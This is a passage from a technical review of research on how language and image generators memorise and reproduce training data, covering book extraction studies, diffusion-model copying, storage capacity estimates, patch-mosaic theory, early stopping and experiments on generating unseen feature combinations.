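All three models had trained on Books3. (The numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.)

A model that can reproduce a book in fifty-token pieces may not be able to generate the whole book in sequence. To test this, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter book and had it continue from its own output, choosing likely continuations by a fixed search instead of at random. The program supplied the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, but the model generated everything else after the opening words. The output was a nearly exact copy of the roughly 300-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect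 match. Most of the differences were in formatting.

A low average can hide extensive memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed greatly on the same book. The share of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* that passed the test was 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 3.9 percent for a DeepSeek model. The results also depend on the length of the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama's share rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent when the prompt contained 800 tokens of the book instead of 50.

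Half of the 200 books were a random sample. The researchers picked the others, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of all books a model has memorised.

Commercial models can also memorize nearly whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models that were on the market in 2025. Because the outputs were less exact, they used stricter length rules. They joined matching stretches separated by only a few words and counted the result only if at least 100 words matched. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1.

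These results come from single runs under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. They are also the striking cases, since most of the experiments recovered 10 percent or less of a book. The team tried thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they extracted nearly the full text of four books, two of them still in copyright.

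Courts have begun to consider whether a model that stores a work in this way is a copy of it. The findings are weaker evidence about creativity. A model that can recite a famous novel has stored it, but this is little evidence of where the sentences in a new story come from.

### What makes copying more likely

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of copying. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least a hundred near-duplicates in its training data, although their search targeted repeated images and would have missed most others. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images behind the closest matches occurred 34.1 times on average, against 11.6 for a typical image. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images used to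 train the first Stable Diffusion were near-duplicates.

The same thing happens with text. Microsoft's Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues found that it could reproduce a few passages from one. These passages were quotations that appear widely on the web, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

Generators trained on few images copy them even when none is repeated, so repetition can't fully explain copying. When Somepalli and colleagues trained a generator on 300 photographs of faces, most of its outputs were extremely similar to one of the photographs. With 3,000 photographs, obvious copies became infrequent. With the full collection of 30,000, the generated faces were, on the whole, no closer to the training photographs than those photographs were to one another.

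Gu and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10. A generator trained on all 50,000 pictures produced no copies by the ratio test. When they used only 1,000 pictures and trained for ten times as long as usual, over 90 percent of the outputs were copies. In theory, a diffusion model that fitted its training examples perfectly would produce only copies, and a real model can come close to this when its training set is small.

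They also found that copying returned when they attached random labels to the pictures. More than 65 percent of the outputs were then copies, even with all 50,000 pictures in the training set. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, suggest that a label or caption narrows the set of examples that influence the output, so the model behaves as if it had trained on fewer pictures. If so, an unusual caption could lead the model to reproduce the particular picture it was attached to in training.

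Larger models can memorise more. When Gu and colleagues made their network two and a half times as wide, the number of pictures it could copy almost completely rose from about 1,000 to about 5,000. Adding layers increased copying only up to a point. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the largest model memorised more than 95 percent of its examples within 4,000 passes through the data, while the smallest barely reached 10 percent after 100,000 passes. Larger language models also generally memorise more, but not of every book. Pythia 12B could reproduce more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50 percent level than a Llama model nearly six times its size.

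Those experiments also show that models copy more as they train repeatedly on the same data. The size of the training set matters too. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) compared models that had seen each picture equally often, and those with larger training sets still began to copy later.

Researchers disagree about which pictures generators are most likely to copy. Merger and Goldt found that a single generator can copy some of its training pictures while producing new variations on others, and that it mostly copies those with few similar pictures in the training data. As they added training data, copying disappeared first where similar pictures were plentiful. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, likewise expect large models to memorise pictures that are isolated or repeated. But *Diffusion Models Preferentially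 Memorize Prototypical Examples* claims in its title that models memorise typical pictures more readily.

An older result slightly supports the first view. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which occurred only once. Nasr and colleagues got none from Stable Diffusion, however, after trying 10,000. If isolated pictures are at greater risk, artists whose work resembles nobody else's have more reason to worry about copying than those in a crowded genre.

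### How much a generator can store

The file size that Danny O'Brien cited works out at about two bytes for each of two billion training images, which is roughly the number that Somepalli and colleagues give. Nasr and colleagues put it at only 160 million, a more favourable figure for anyone who thinks that the model is an archive. The version of Stable Diffusion that they tested had 890 million parameters, which take up about 3.6 billion bytes at four bytes each, a common format:

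890,000,000 × 4 bytes ÷ 160,000,000 images ≈ 22 bytes per image

An uncompressed 512-by-512 picture takes up 786,432 bytes. Reducing that to 22 bytes would mean compressing it by a factor of more than 35,000, which is far too much to keep a recognisable copy of every picture.

File size also overstates how much a model can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small text models by training them on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no grammar or other pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The researchers calculated how much each model would help compress its training strings, and increased the number of strings until the total saving stopped growing.

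The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises other estimates of how much language models store, the lowest of which is about 2 bits per parameter.

None of these studies measured Stable Diffusion this way, and an image model might have a different limit. If 3.6 bits per parameter is about right, Stable Diffusion's total capacity would be about 400 million bytes, which is 2.5 bytes for each of 160 million images, or 1.6 bits for each of two billion.

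But these are averages, and a model need not divide its capacity evenly among pictures. The 109 pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted would take up about 86 million bytes uncompressed, roughly a fifth of the estimated capacity, and far less if compressed. A model could therefore easily hold whole copies of a small number of pictures.

The same holds for books. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on around 7 trillion bytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 billion bytes, about 1/2,000 of that text. That would still be enough for about 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters, if the model learned nothing else.

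When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. With more text than that, the models stored less about each example and relied more on patterns shared by many examples.

### Memorisation without copies

A model can also depend on particular training examples without reproducing any of them. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) call this structural memorisation, meaning that a diffusion model systematically treats pictures from its training data differently from other pictures.

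They took some pictures that a model had trained on and others held back from training, added the same amount of noise to both, and measured how well the model restored them. The gap is the extra error on the unseen pictures, as a fraction of the error on the training pictures:

gap = (error on unseen pictures − error on training pictures) ÷ error on training pictures

If a model's error were 10 on training pictures and 12 on unseen ones, the gap would be 0.2. Every model tested had a gap, and it was larger in models that were bigger, had trained for longer or had smaller training sets. After enough training, a model kept getting better at restoring its training pictures but got worse at restoring unseen ones.

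The gap was widest at moderate noise levels. Nasr and colleagues, who had noticed something similar, offered a plausible explanation. A slightly noisy picture is easy to restore whether or not the model was trained on it, and a very noisy one is too hard either way, so training on the picture makes a difference at the levels in between.

Kaiser and Kollmann then looked for the same bias while a model was generating new images. They interrupted the process partway, took the model's current guess at the finished picture, and compared it with the twenty most similar training pictures and the twenty most similar ones held back from training. The guesses' bias towards the training pictures grew with more training and larger models.

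The ratio test cannot detect this effect, because no single training picture has to stand out as the source. The effect is evidence that generators depend on their particular examples more than counts of copies suggest, but not that everything they produce is an undetected copy. The guesses did not become less similar to the held-back pictures, which might have happened if the model were closing in on a few training examples. The finished images can still be new, though they would presumably have been slightly different if the model had trained on the held-back pictures instead.

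## Why do image generators produce images they were never shown?

Most pictures from a large image generator are not copies by any of the usual tests. This is surprising because developers train a diffusion model to restore its training pictures from noisy versions, and a model that did this as well as possible would generate only those pictures. As the physicist Giulio Biroli says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." Researchers broadly agree that anything new in a generated picture must therefore come from the model falling short of its training objective. They disagree about what makes models fall short, and about why the results so often look like good pictures instead of damaged copies.

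### What a perfect denoiser would do

Estimating the noise in a picture and estimating the clean picture are the same task, because subtracting the noise from the noisy picture leaves the clean one. Researchers call a program that estimates the clean picture a denoiser. A denoiser is trained to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the original, averaged over many trials, and the estimate that does this is the mean of the possible originals. For example, if a hidden number is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best guess by this measure is 5, even though the number is never 5.

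Suppose the training set consists of the pictures *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ, and a program has added noise with standard deviation σ to one of them, giving the noisy picture *x*. Any of the training pictures could be the source, but the ones closer to *x* are likelier. For ordinary bell-curve noise, the probability that *a*ᵢ is the source is proportional to

exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2σ²)

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between *x* and *a*ᵢ. Dividing each of these numbers by their total gives weights that add up to 1, and the best possible estimate is the weighted average

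*D*(*x*) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The weights depend heavily on the noise level, σ. For example, two training pictures might be at distances of 10 and 11 from the noisy one. When σ is 10, the closer picture gets only 11 percent more weight than the other, so the estimate is nearly an even blend. When σ is 1, the closer picture gets about 36,000 times as much weight as the other, so the estimate is almost identical to it.

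Papers on diffusion models usually discuss the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of probability. At any noisy picture, it points in the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable most quickly. With a single training picture *a*, the score is (*a* − *x*)/σ², an arrow from *x* towards *a*. With several, it is the average of the arrows, using the same weights as before:

score(*x*) = (*D*(*x*) − *x*) / σ²

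A model that has learned the best denoiser has therefore also learned the score. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trace the formula behind this result to statistical papers from 1956 and 1961.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the score while lowering the noise level σ. In one common version, each time the program lowers σ by 1 percent, it moves the picture 1 percent of the way towards *D*(*x*). This version adds no further randomness, so the starting noise completely determines the result.

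*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that with a perfect denoiser, this process has a feedback loop. If the picture drifts closer to one training example, that example gets more weight, which pulls the picture closer still. Soon one example has nearly all the weight, and the picture turns into a copy of it. For real pictures this happens early, while the image is still very noisy, because training pictures lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. More data would help only if the number of pictures grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, and no collection is nearly that large.

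### An example with two training points

The same thing happens if each "picture" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. The weighted average then simplifies to

*D*(*x*) = tanh(*x*/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. For comparison, consider a cruder denoiser that can only multiply *x* by some constant at each noise level. The best constant is 1/(1 + σ²), so this linear denoiser estimates *x*/(1 + σ²). For a noisy value of 0.5, the two give these estimates:

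| Noise level σ | Optimal denoiser | Best linear denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The optimal and linear estimates nearly agree when there is a lot of noise. As the noise falls, the optimal estimate moves to the training point at 1, while the linear estimate approaches 0.5 and so leaves the value unchanged.

When run to the end, the optimal denoiser turns every positive starting value into +1 and every negative one into −1. The linear denoiser divides the starting value by √(1 + σ₀²), where σ₀ is the noise level at the start. If σ₀ is 10, a start of 5 becomes 0.50 and a start of −14 becomes −1.39. The starting values follow a bell curve, so the outputs do too, with the same average and spread as the two training points. More generally, Levine and Weiss (2026) prove in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and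 Creativity* that the best linear denoiser always generates a bell-shaped distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data, whatever the data's other properties.

The linear denoiser is worse than the optimal one at removing noise, the task it was trained for. When σ is 0.5, its average squared error is 0.20, compared with about 0.07. But only the linear denoiser produces anything new. Nearly a third of its outputs lie below −1 or above +1, which on the five-step scale counts as a feature outside the training range.

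Whether the new values make sense depends on what the numbers represent. If they are the heights of two adults relative to the average, most values in between are plausible heights. If they record whether a light is on or off, 0.3 is meaningless, and only about a tenth of the outputs are within 0.1 of a real setting. The two training points are the same in both cases, so the denoiser can't learn from them whether to fill the gap. Its imperfect fit produces both the novelty and the errors.

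Something similar happens in full-sized networks. In *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) randomly altered the parameters of trained generators, which reduced copying. Alterations that ignored how the training error varied with the parameters could also spoil the models' fit and ruin their pictures. When the researchers kept to settings where the error stayed low, the models copied less and still generalised.

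### Mosaics of small patches

Most pictures from real generators are sharp and show recognisable things. If the generators fell short in the way the linear denoiser does, their pictures would be hazy blends of everything in the training set. Kamb and Ganguli looked for a kind of shortfall that would explain the sharp pictures, and found a candidate in the convolutional network, a standard design for programs that process images.

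A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across the whole picture and does the same calculation at every position. This restricts the network in two ways. It is local, meaning that its estimate for a pixel depends only on a limited patch of the picture around that pixel. It is also equivariant, meaning that shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount. An equivariant network has no direct way to tell whether a patch comes from the top or bottom of the picture.

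Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It uses the same weighted average as before, but separately for every pixel. To estimate a pixel, it compares the noisy patch around it with every patch of the same size in the training pictures, whatever the patch's position. It then averages the centre pixels of those training patches, giving closer matches more weight.

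With equivariance alone, a network could produce only training pictures shifted sideways or up and down, which are still copies. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different training pictures, but each patch would have to stay where it was in the original. With both restrictions, it can place any patch anywhere in the new image.

The feedback loop that causes a perfect denoiser to copy training images still operates, but within each patch. Nearby pixels share most of their surroundings, so they tend to end up matching the same training picture, while pixels too far apart to share a patch can match different ones. Kamb and Ganguli prove that when the process converges, every pixel in the result has exactly the colour of the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

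Their simplest example uses two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. Every patch in the training set is a single colour, so each pixel in a finished picture only has to match the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. A lone black pixel on a white background doesn't meet this condition, because eight of the nine pixels are white. Black pixels can appear in a stripe two pixels thick, where six of the nine pixels centred on each one are black.

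Suppose the pictures this permits are six pixels square and the edges wrap around, so that the top row borders the bottom one. The black and white parts must each be at least two rows thick, so a horizontal black stripe can be two, three or four rows thick. It can start at any of six rows, which makes 18 pictures. Vertical stripes make another 18, and the two training pictures bring the total to 38, without counting any patterns that aren't stripes. For pictures 32 pixels square, which have room for many stripes, the same kind of count gives about 9.7 million, all permitted by just two training pictures.

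Kamb and Ganguli measured trained networks and found that each pixel's estimate depended on a patch that shrank during generation, from a wide area at the start to about three pixels across at the end. The networks settled the broad layout first and the details later. The researchers set the patch sizes in their equations to match these measurements and took nothing else from the trained networks.

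To test the theory, they gave a trained network and the equations the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. They measured agreement by *r*², which is 1 if the pixel values in one picture perfectly predict those in the other and 0 if they don't help at all. They also compared the network's pictures with those of a perfect denoiser, which always copies. These are the medians over 100 pictures:

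| Training pictures | Agreement with patch theory | Agreement with pure copying |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The first four rows are for a simple convolutional network, and the agreement is remarkable for a theory that involves no training. But the figures for pure copying are a reason to treat the measure with caution. They show that even a wrong prediction can score a respectable 0.68, presumably because one garment on a plain background looks much like another.

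The last row matters more for commercial products. Attention is a type of layer that lets every part of a picture influence every other part, however distant, so a network that has it is not local. The patch theory still predicts this network's pictures much better than pure copying does, but it misses a good deal. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the theory's less coherent mosaic into a coherent object, often by isolating a foreground object and smoothing the background. Some of its other pictures made sense but looked little like the prediction.

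### Extra legs and extra fingers

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw objects with the wrong number of parts, a well-known fault. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes produced trousers with three legs, shirts with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the theory's equations produced the same mistakes when given the same noise. In the late stages of generation, the patches were less than about five pixels across, so each part of the picture became a trouser leg or not without any information about how many legs there were elsewhere. The trousers could therefore end up with three legs even though every patch looked like a patch of real trousers.

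Kamb had suspected something like this from the start. He told Quanta Magazine that the extra fingers in early generated images reminded him of how embryos develop. Cells respond to their neighbours without an overall plan, and occasionally a hand forms with too many fingers. The evidence from clothes is strong, but applying it to the hands drawn by large commercial generators requires a further inference, because those generators use attention and produce much bigger pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) showed one suggestive case when they presented the work at a conference, a three-eyed dog generated by a network with attention. The eyes lined up with features in the picture the patch theory had predicted from the same noise.

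Of the five steps on the scale, the theory most directly explains rearranged pieces. It comes closer than any other account of how generators work to Crabapple's charge that they mash existing art together. But the pieces end up about three pixels wide, so nobody could recognise a picture from one of them. A striped picture made from a black one and a white one is better described as an unseen combination of known features.

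The theory also implies that a mosaic can't contain a colour that occurs nowhere in the training pictures, but a mosaic can have new features that depend on the whole picture. For example, it could show three-legged trousers even if no garment in the training set had three legs.

### Is locality a property of the network or of the pictures?

Other researchers have independently found evidence that locality matters. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* combined many denoisers that each worked on one part of a picture, and the results resembled those of trained networks more closely than the results of earlier methods did.

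Researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) that it comes from the pictures. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar colours and distant ones are much less related, so any good denoiser will learn to rely on the neighbours. They show that the best linear denoiser is also local, even though it has no convolutional filters. On specialised collections of pictures, the areas that matter for each pixel have very different shapes. A denoiser they built on this principle predicted a trained network's estimates better than earlier hand-designed denoisers had.

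Levine and Weiss think neither explanation is sufficient. They trained several versions of a U-Net, a widely used convolutional design that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it. They trained every version on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated pictures from the same noise. The standard version, with three shrinking stages, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four stages it mostly produced copies of the training photographs, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Cutting the number of channels, which limits how many features the network can track, made the faces blurry.

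Every version had the same training data, so the statistics of the data can't fully explain the differences between them. Locality can't either, because the blurry version drew on an area the same size as the standard one did. Levine and Weiss conclude that a generator works well only if its network's built-in tendencies happen to suit the kind of picture it is trained on. This fits the two-point example, where a denoiser that fills gaps does well with heights and badly with light switches. However, the experiment used a very small training set, and some of these differences might shrink with more data.

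Attention remains the main gap in this line of work. In *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, Finn (2025) theorizes that attention arranges local features to be consistent across the whole image, and confirms the effect on a purpose-built set of images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea of local, equivariant denoisers to models that use a fixed list of possible values instead of continuous ones, but leaves attention for future work. If Finn is right, attention would help generators produce unseen combinations that make sense as whole images, which small patches alone often fail to do. Biroli's view that the patch theory is "a very important part of the story" but not all of it still seems fair.

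### Two networks that generate the same face

Another experiment suggests that a generator can become nearly independent of the particular pictures it was trained on. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of face photographs and divided it into two sets with no pictures in common. They trained one network on each set, then had both generate images from the same noise.

With 100 photographs or fewer in each set, each network copied photographs from its own set, so the two produced different faces. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any photograph in either training set.

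This is hard to explain if each network was reproducing its own photographs, since they had none in common. Both must have learned something about face photographs in general. The patch theory may be consistent with this. With enough photographs, almost any small patch in one set will have a close match in the other, so the two mosaics could look much the same.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined what their networks did to a noisy picture. In effect, each network broke the picture down into simple wavy patterns that followed its outlines and filled its smooth regions. It kept the patterns that stood out from the noise and shrank the rest. Ideally, a pattern of strength *s* should be multiplied by

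*s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

which is close to 1 for a strong pattern and close to 0 for a weak one. If *s* is 1, this is exactly the linear denoiser from the two-point example. The difference is that the network chooses a new set of patterns for each picture, which helps it keep edges sharp.

These patterns suit photographs, which consist largely of smooth regions separated by outlines. When the researchers trained the networks on artificial pictures that suited a different set of patterns, the networks still used the same sort and denoised less well as a result. Agreement between two networks therefore shows only that the choice of photographs no longer matters much. Both could still be wrong, and since these two shared a design, they would also share its biases.

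This account explains how generators make unseen combinations of known features, such as a face that belongs to nobody but has familiar kinds of eyes, hair and lighting. It gives little reason to expect anything beyond that. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the more accurately a network learns what photographs of faces are like, the more reliably it will produce photographs of faces. The networks also depended on human work, since each needed about 100,000 photographs, though no particular photograph was necessary.

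### Training that stops before copying begins

Neither account explains why large networks don't learn the perfect denoiser, even though many are flexible enough to do so, at least for small collections of pictures. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Biroli, Tony Bonnaire, Raphaël Urfin and Marc Mézard found that training time is part of the reason.

One study trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey pictures of faces and tested the outputs throughout training. In a network with four million parameters, the quality of the generated faces levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures there were. Copying started after roughly 300 steps for every picture in the training set, which would be 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures and nearly ten million with 32,768. Between the point where quality levels off and the point where copying starts, the network produces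 good new faces, and a developer who stops training then never sees the copying. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying would begin before the faces were good.

The two-point example helps explain why copying takes longer to learn. When σ is 0.1, the optimal denoiser tanh(*x*/σ²) rises steeply from −1 to +1, with a slope of 100 at the midpoint, while the linear denoiser has a slope of only 0.99. Neural networks tend to learn gently varying functions first and steep ones much later. The gentle part of the score is roughly the same for any large sample of faces, but the steep parts depend on which faces the sample contains. A partly trained network has learned mostly the gentle part, so it behaves as if it had been fitted to faces in general.

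Commercial training sets are so large that a model should have to train for a very long time before it starts copying. Pictures that occur many times in the training set are an exception, as the copies extracted from Stable Diffusion showed. Wider networks reached good quality sooner but also started copying sooner.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* also describes a case where the length of training doesn't matter. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the perfect denoiser, so it would not copy its training pictures however long it trained.

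Levine and Weiss showed a version of this with simple networks whose internal layers had limited width. Trained on 1,000 faces, a network 1,000 units wide reproduced its training pictures exactly. Networks 500 and 100 units wide produced new pictures, but the narrower network lost more detail. Another of their denoisers, which used polynomials of degree 27, produced near-copies from some starting noise and new faces from the rest.

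How much this applies to a real generator depends on its size relative to its training set. Stable Diffusion is far too small to hold copies of most of its training images, but the networks in laboratory experiments are often more than large enough to hold theirs. Language models have a measured limit of 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same limit applies to these networks, one with 93 million parameters could store about 335 million bits, while 2,048 uncompressed CIFAR-10 pictures take up only about 50 million.

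Early stopping and limited capacity both explain why outputs go beyond copying, the lowest step of the scale. They explain much less about how far up the scale the outputs get, because a model that fails to copy could just as well produce incoherent images.

### What the explanations leave open

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, distinguish novelty (outputs are not copies) from fidelity (outputs are realistic and as varied as real pictures). They consider the problem of novelty largely solved, because developers stop training long before a network could memorise a large collection. It is still unclear how fidelity arises at the same time. They group the existing explanations into limited capacity, the training procedure and network design, and write that the interactions between these "remain poorly understood".

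Experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the size of the network relative to the training data doesn't by itself determine how realistic the outputs are. Using more training pictures delayed copying and made the outputs more realistic. Using a larger network made copying start earlier, but it also made the outputs more realistic. If only relative size mattered, these two changes should have had opposite effects on quality. Adjusting the parameters in bigger steps, or after smaller batches of pictures, also improved the best quality the network reached before it started to copy, and existing theory only partly explains this.

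The generated pictures became more like real ones, then less like them for a while, then more like them again. This surprised the researchers, who had expected steady improvement until copying began. They tested one explanation, that the network learns broad structure before fine detail, and found no support for it. The temporary decline did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may occur only with smaller collections.

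They also found that the standard measures of quality hardly changed whether they compared the outputs with the training pictures or with pictures held back from training, even after the network had begun to copy. A good score on such a measure is therefore no evidence that a generator has produced anything new.

Marion and Wu used only U-Nets because different designs are hard to compare fairly. Their experiments therefore can't show how working patch by patch and stopping early affect each other, and the findings may not hold for much larger models. They suggest that future work give a generator a prompt unlike any in its training data and judge how realistic the picture is. A good result could not then be explained by the generator copying a training example with the same description.

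## Can image generators go beyond their examples, even to new art styles?

If a commercial image generator draws a purple triangle, it is hard to say whether it has gone beyond its examples, because its billions of training pictures may include purple triangles. Researchers avoid this problem by making their own training pictures from a few features they control, such as shape, colour and number. They leave some possibilities out and then ask the trained generator for them.

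Researchers can leave a combination of familiar features, such as purple triangles, or a range of values, such as all circles above a certain size, out of the training images. On the five-step scale, a circle above that size ranks one step higher than a purple triangle.

### Values outside the training range

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, ran both kinds of test on small diffusion models they trained from scratch. The pictures showed simple shapes and were 64 pixels square. Each came with the exact values of its features instead of a caption. A program measured whether the generated pictures had the requested values. For example, a circle passed if its radius was within about 5 percent of the requested size, and an arrow passed if it pointed within 5 degrees of the requested direction.

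The models succeeded on all the values they had trained on. They also did well on unseen values that lay between trained ones, such as a radius of 12.5 pixels, but much less well outside the range:

| Feature | Values in training | Values tested outside the range | Success between trained values | Success outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
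| Position of a circle | Up to 18 pixels from the centre each way | About 5 to 6 pixels further out | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Direction of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | not tested | 52.5% |

The models did extrapolate a little. They passed about half of the out-of-range size tests, while a program that always drew the nearest trained size would have passed 7.1 percent. In every training run, the model could usually draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but not 27 or more. This limit moved with the training range, since a model trained instead on radii from 11 to 26 pixels could draw circles with radii up to at least 32 pixels.

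The arrow results depended heavily on chance. The researchers trained ten models on identical pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training. All ten were almost equally accurate within the range of directions in those pictures. Outside it, four drew practically every arrow correctly, three made moderate errors and three failed badly near 0 degrees, where one drew X-shaped blobs. A developer who tested only familiar directions could not have told the good models from the bad ones.

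The arrow test was also less demanding than the others. Directions form a circle, so the missing ones lie in a gap between 315 and 45 degrees, and drawing them is arguably interpolation.

Training on eight times as many pictures made no clear difference to any of the four features. A model with about fourteen times as many parameters did better on average at position and number, but not at size or direction. The form of the request mattered more. When the researchers replaced the exact numbers with sentences, converted for the model by a standard text encoder, success on unseen sizes within the range fell from 96.8 percent to 13.3 percent. Outside the range it fell to zero. This result comes from a single run, but it is relevant to commercial generators because people usually ask them for pictures in words.

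Sethi and colleagues also gave written requests to eight already trained generators, including Stable Diffusion and the more recent FLUX.2 klein. None followed the requested size better than chance, and the best drew the right number of circles 58 percent of the time. But FLUX.2 klein put the circle in the right part of the picture 89 percent of the time. The researchers didn't control what these generators were trained on, so they can't tell whether any of these successes went beyond the training examples.

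### Unseen combinations

The small models were much better at combining familiar features, as long as they had seen enough other combinations. In these tests, every value appeared somewhere in training, but only about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the possible pairings did. The table shows how often the models got a feature right in pairings they had never seen:

| Feature scored | Paired with | 25% of pairings in training | 50% | 75% |
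|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Number | Colour | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size | Position | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Shape | Position | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Direction | Position | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Shape | Number | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The last row is an exception partly because the scoring program treated touching shapes as a single object of the wrong shape. Most of the pictures in that row had touching shapes.

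In this experiment, the models trained on more pairings were also trained on more pictures. To separate these effects, the researchers fixed the total number of coloured-shape pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000. Accuracy rose when they spread the pictures over more pairings, even though each pairing then had fewer pictures. Adding more pictures of the same pairings made no consistent difference. In a related test, the models got about 40 percent of unseen pairings right if each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and all of them if it had appeared in six or more.

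A likely reason is that a model shown triangles in only one or two colours has little evidence that a triangle can be any colour. If the same holds for art, a generator would learn little from another million pictures in a familiar style, but could learn a lot from far fewer that combine familiar things in new ways. The variety of new human art would then matter more for training generators than its quantity.

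An unusual request can also spoil the ordinary parts of a picture. When the researchers asked for a familiar size at a position outside the training range, the model got the size right only 8.9 percent of the time. But when they asked for an unfamiliar size at a familiar position, the model always got the position right. In a model that handled four features, colour stayed correct whichever other features were out of range.

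Scenes with several objects are harder. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures of coloured spheres and cubes. As they withheld more combinations from training, the models' ability to produce the missing ones collapsed. The models did best at giving two objects an unseen pair of colours, worse at combining a colour with a number of objects, and worst at combining a colour with a spatial arrangement. They also note that text-to-image models get more than 80 percent of single-object requests right on a standard benchmark, but often less than half of those with several objects.

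These results suggest that generators can produce combinations they were not shown. They also show why a generator that has learned thousands of subjects and styles may fail at a particular combination.

### How training affects recombination

Some kinds of generator recombine features better than others. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, compared a diffusion model with MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing codes from a fixed list. They trained both on photographs of faces labelled by gender, hair colour and smile. Each feature had two values, and the photographs included only four of the eight possible combinations. The diffusion model produced a convincing picture of an unsmiling man with blond hair, a combination missing from its training. MaskGIT's version was severely distorted.

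Because the two models differ in several ways, the researchers tested intermediate designs that changed one thing at a time. The most important difference was whether a model predicted values on a continuous scale or chose codes from a list. When a model predicts brightness, training can take account of how close the prediction was. Codes have no such scale, since code 212 need not be any more like code 213 than like code 9. Giving MaskGIT an additional continuous target during training restored some of the missing ability.

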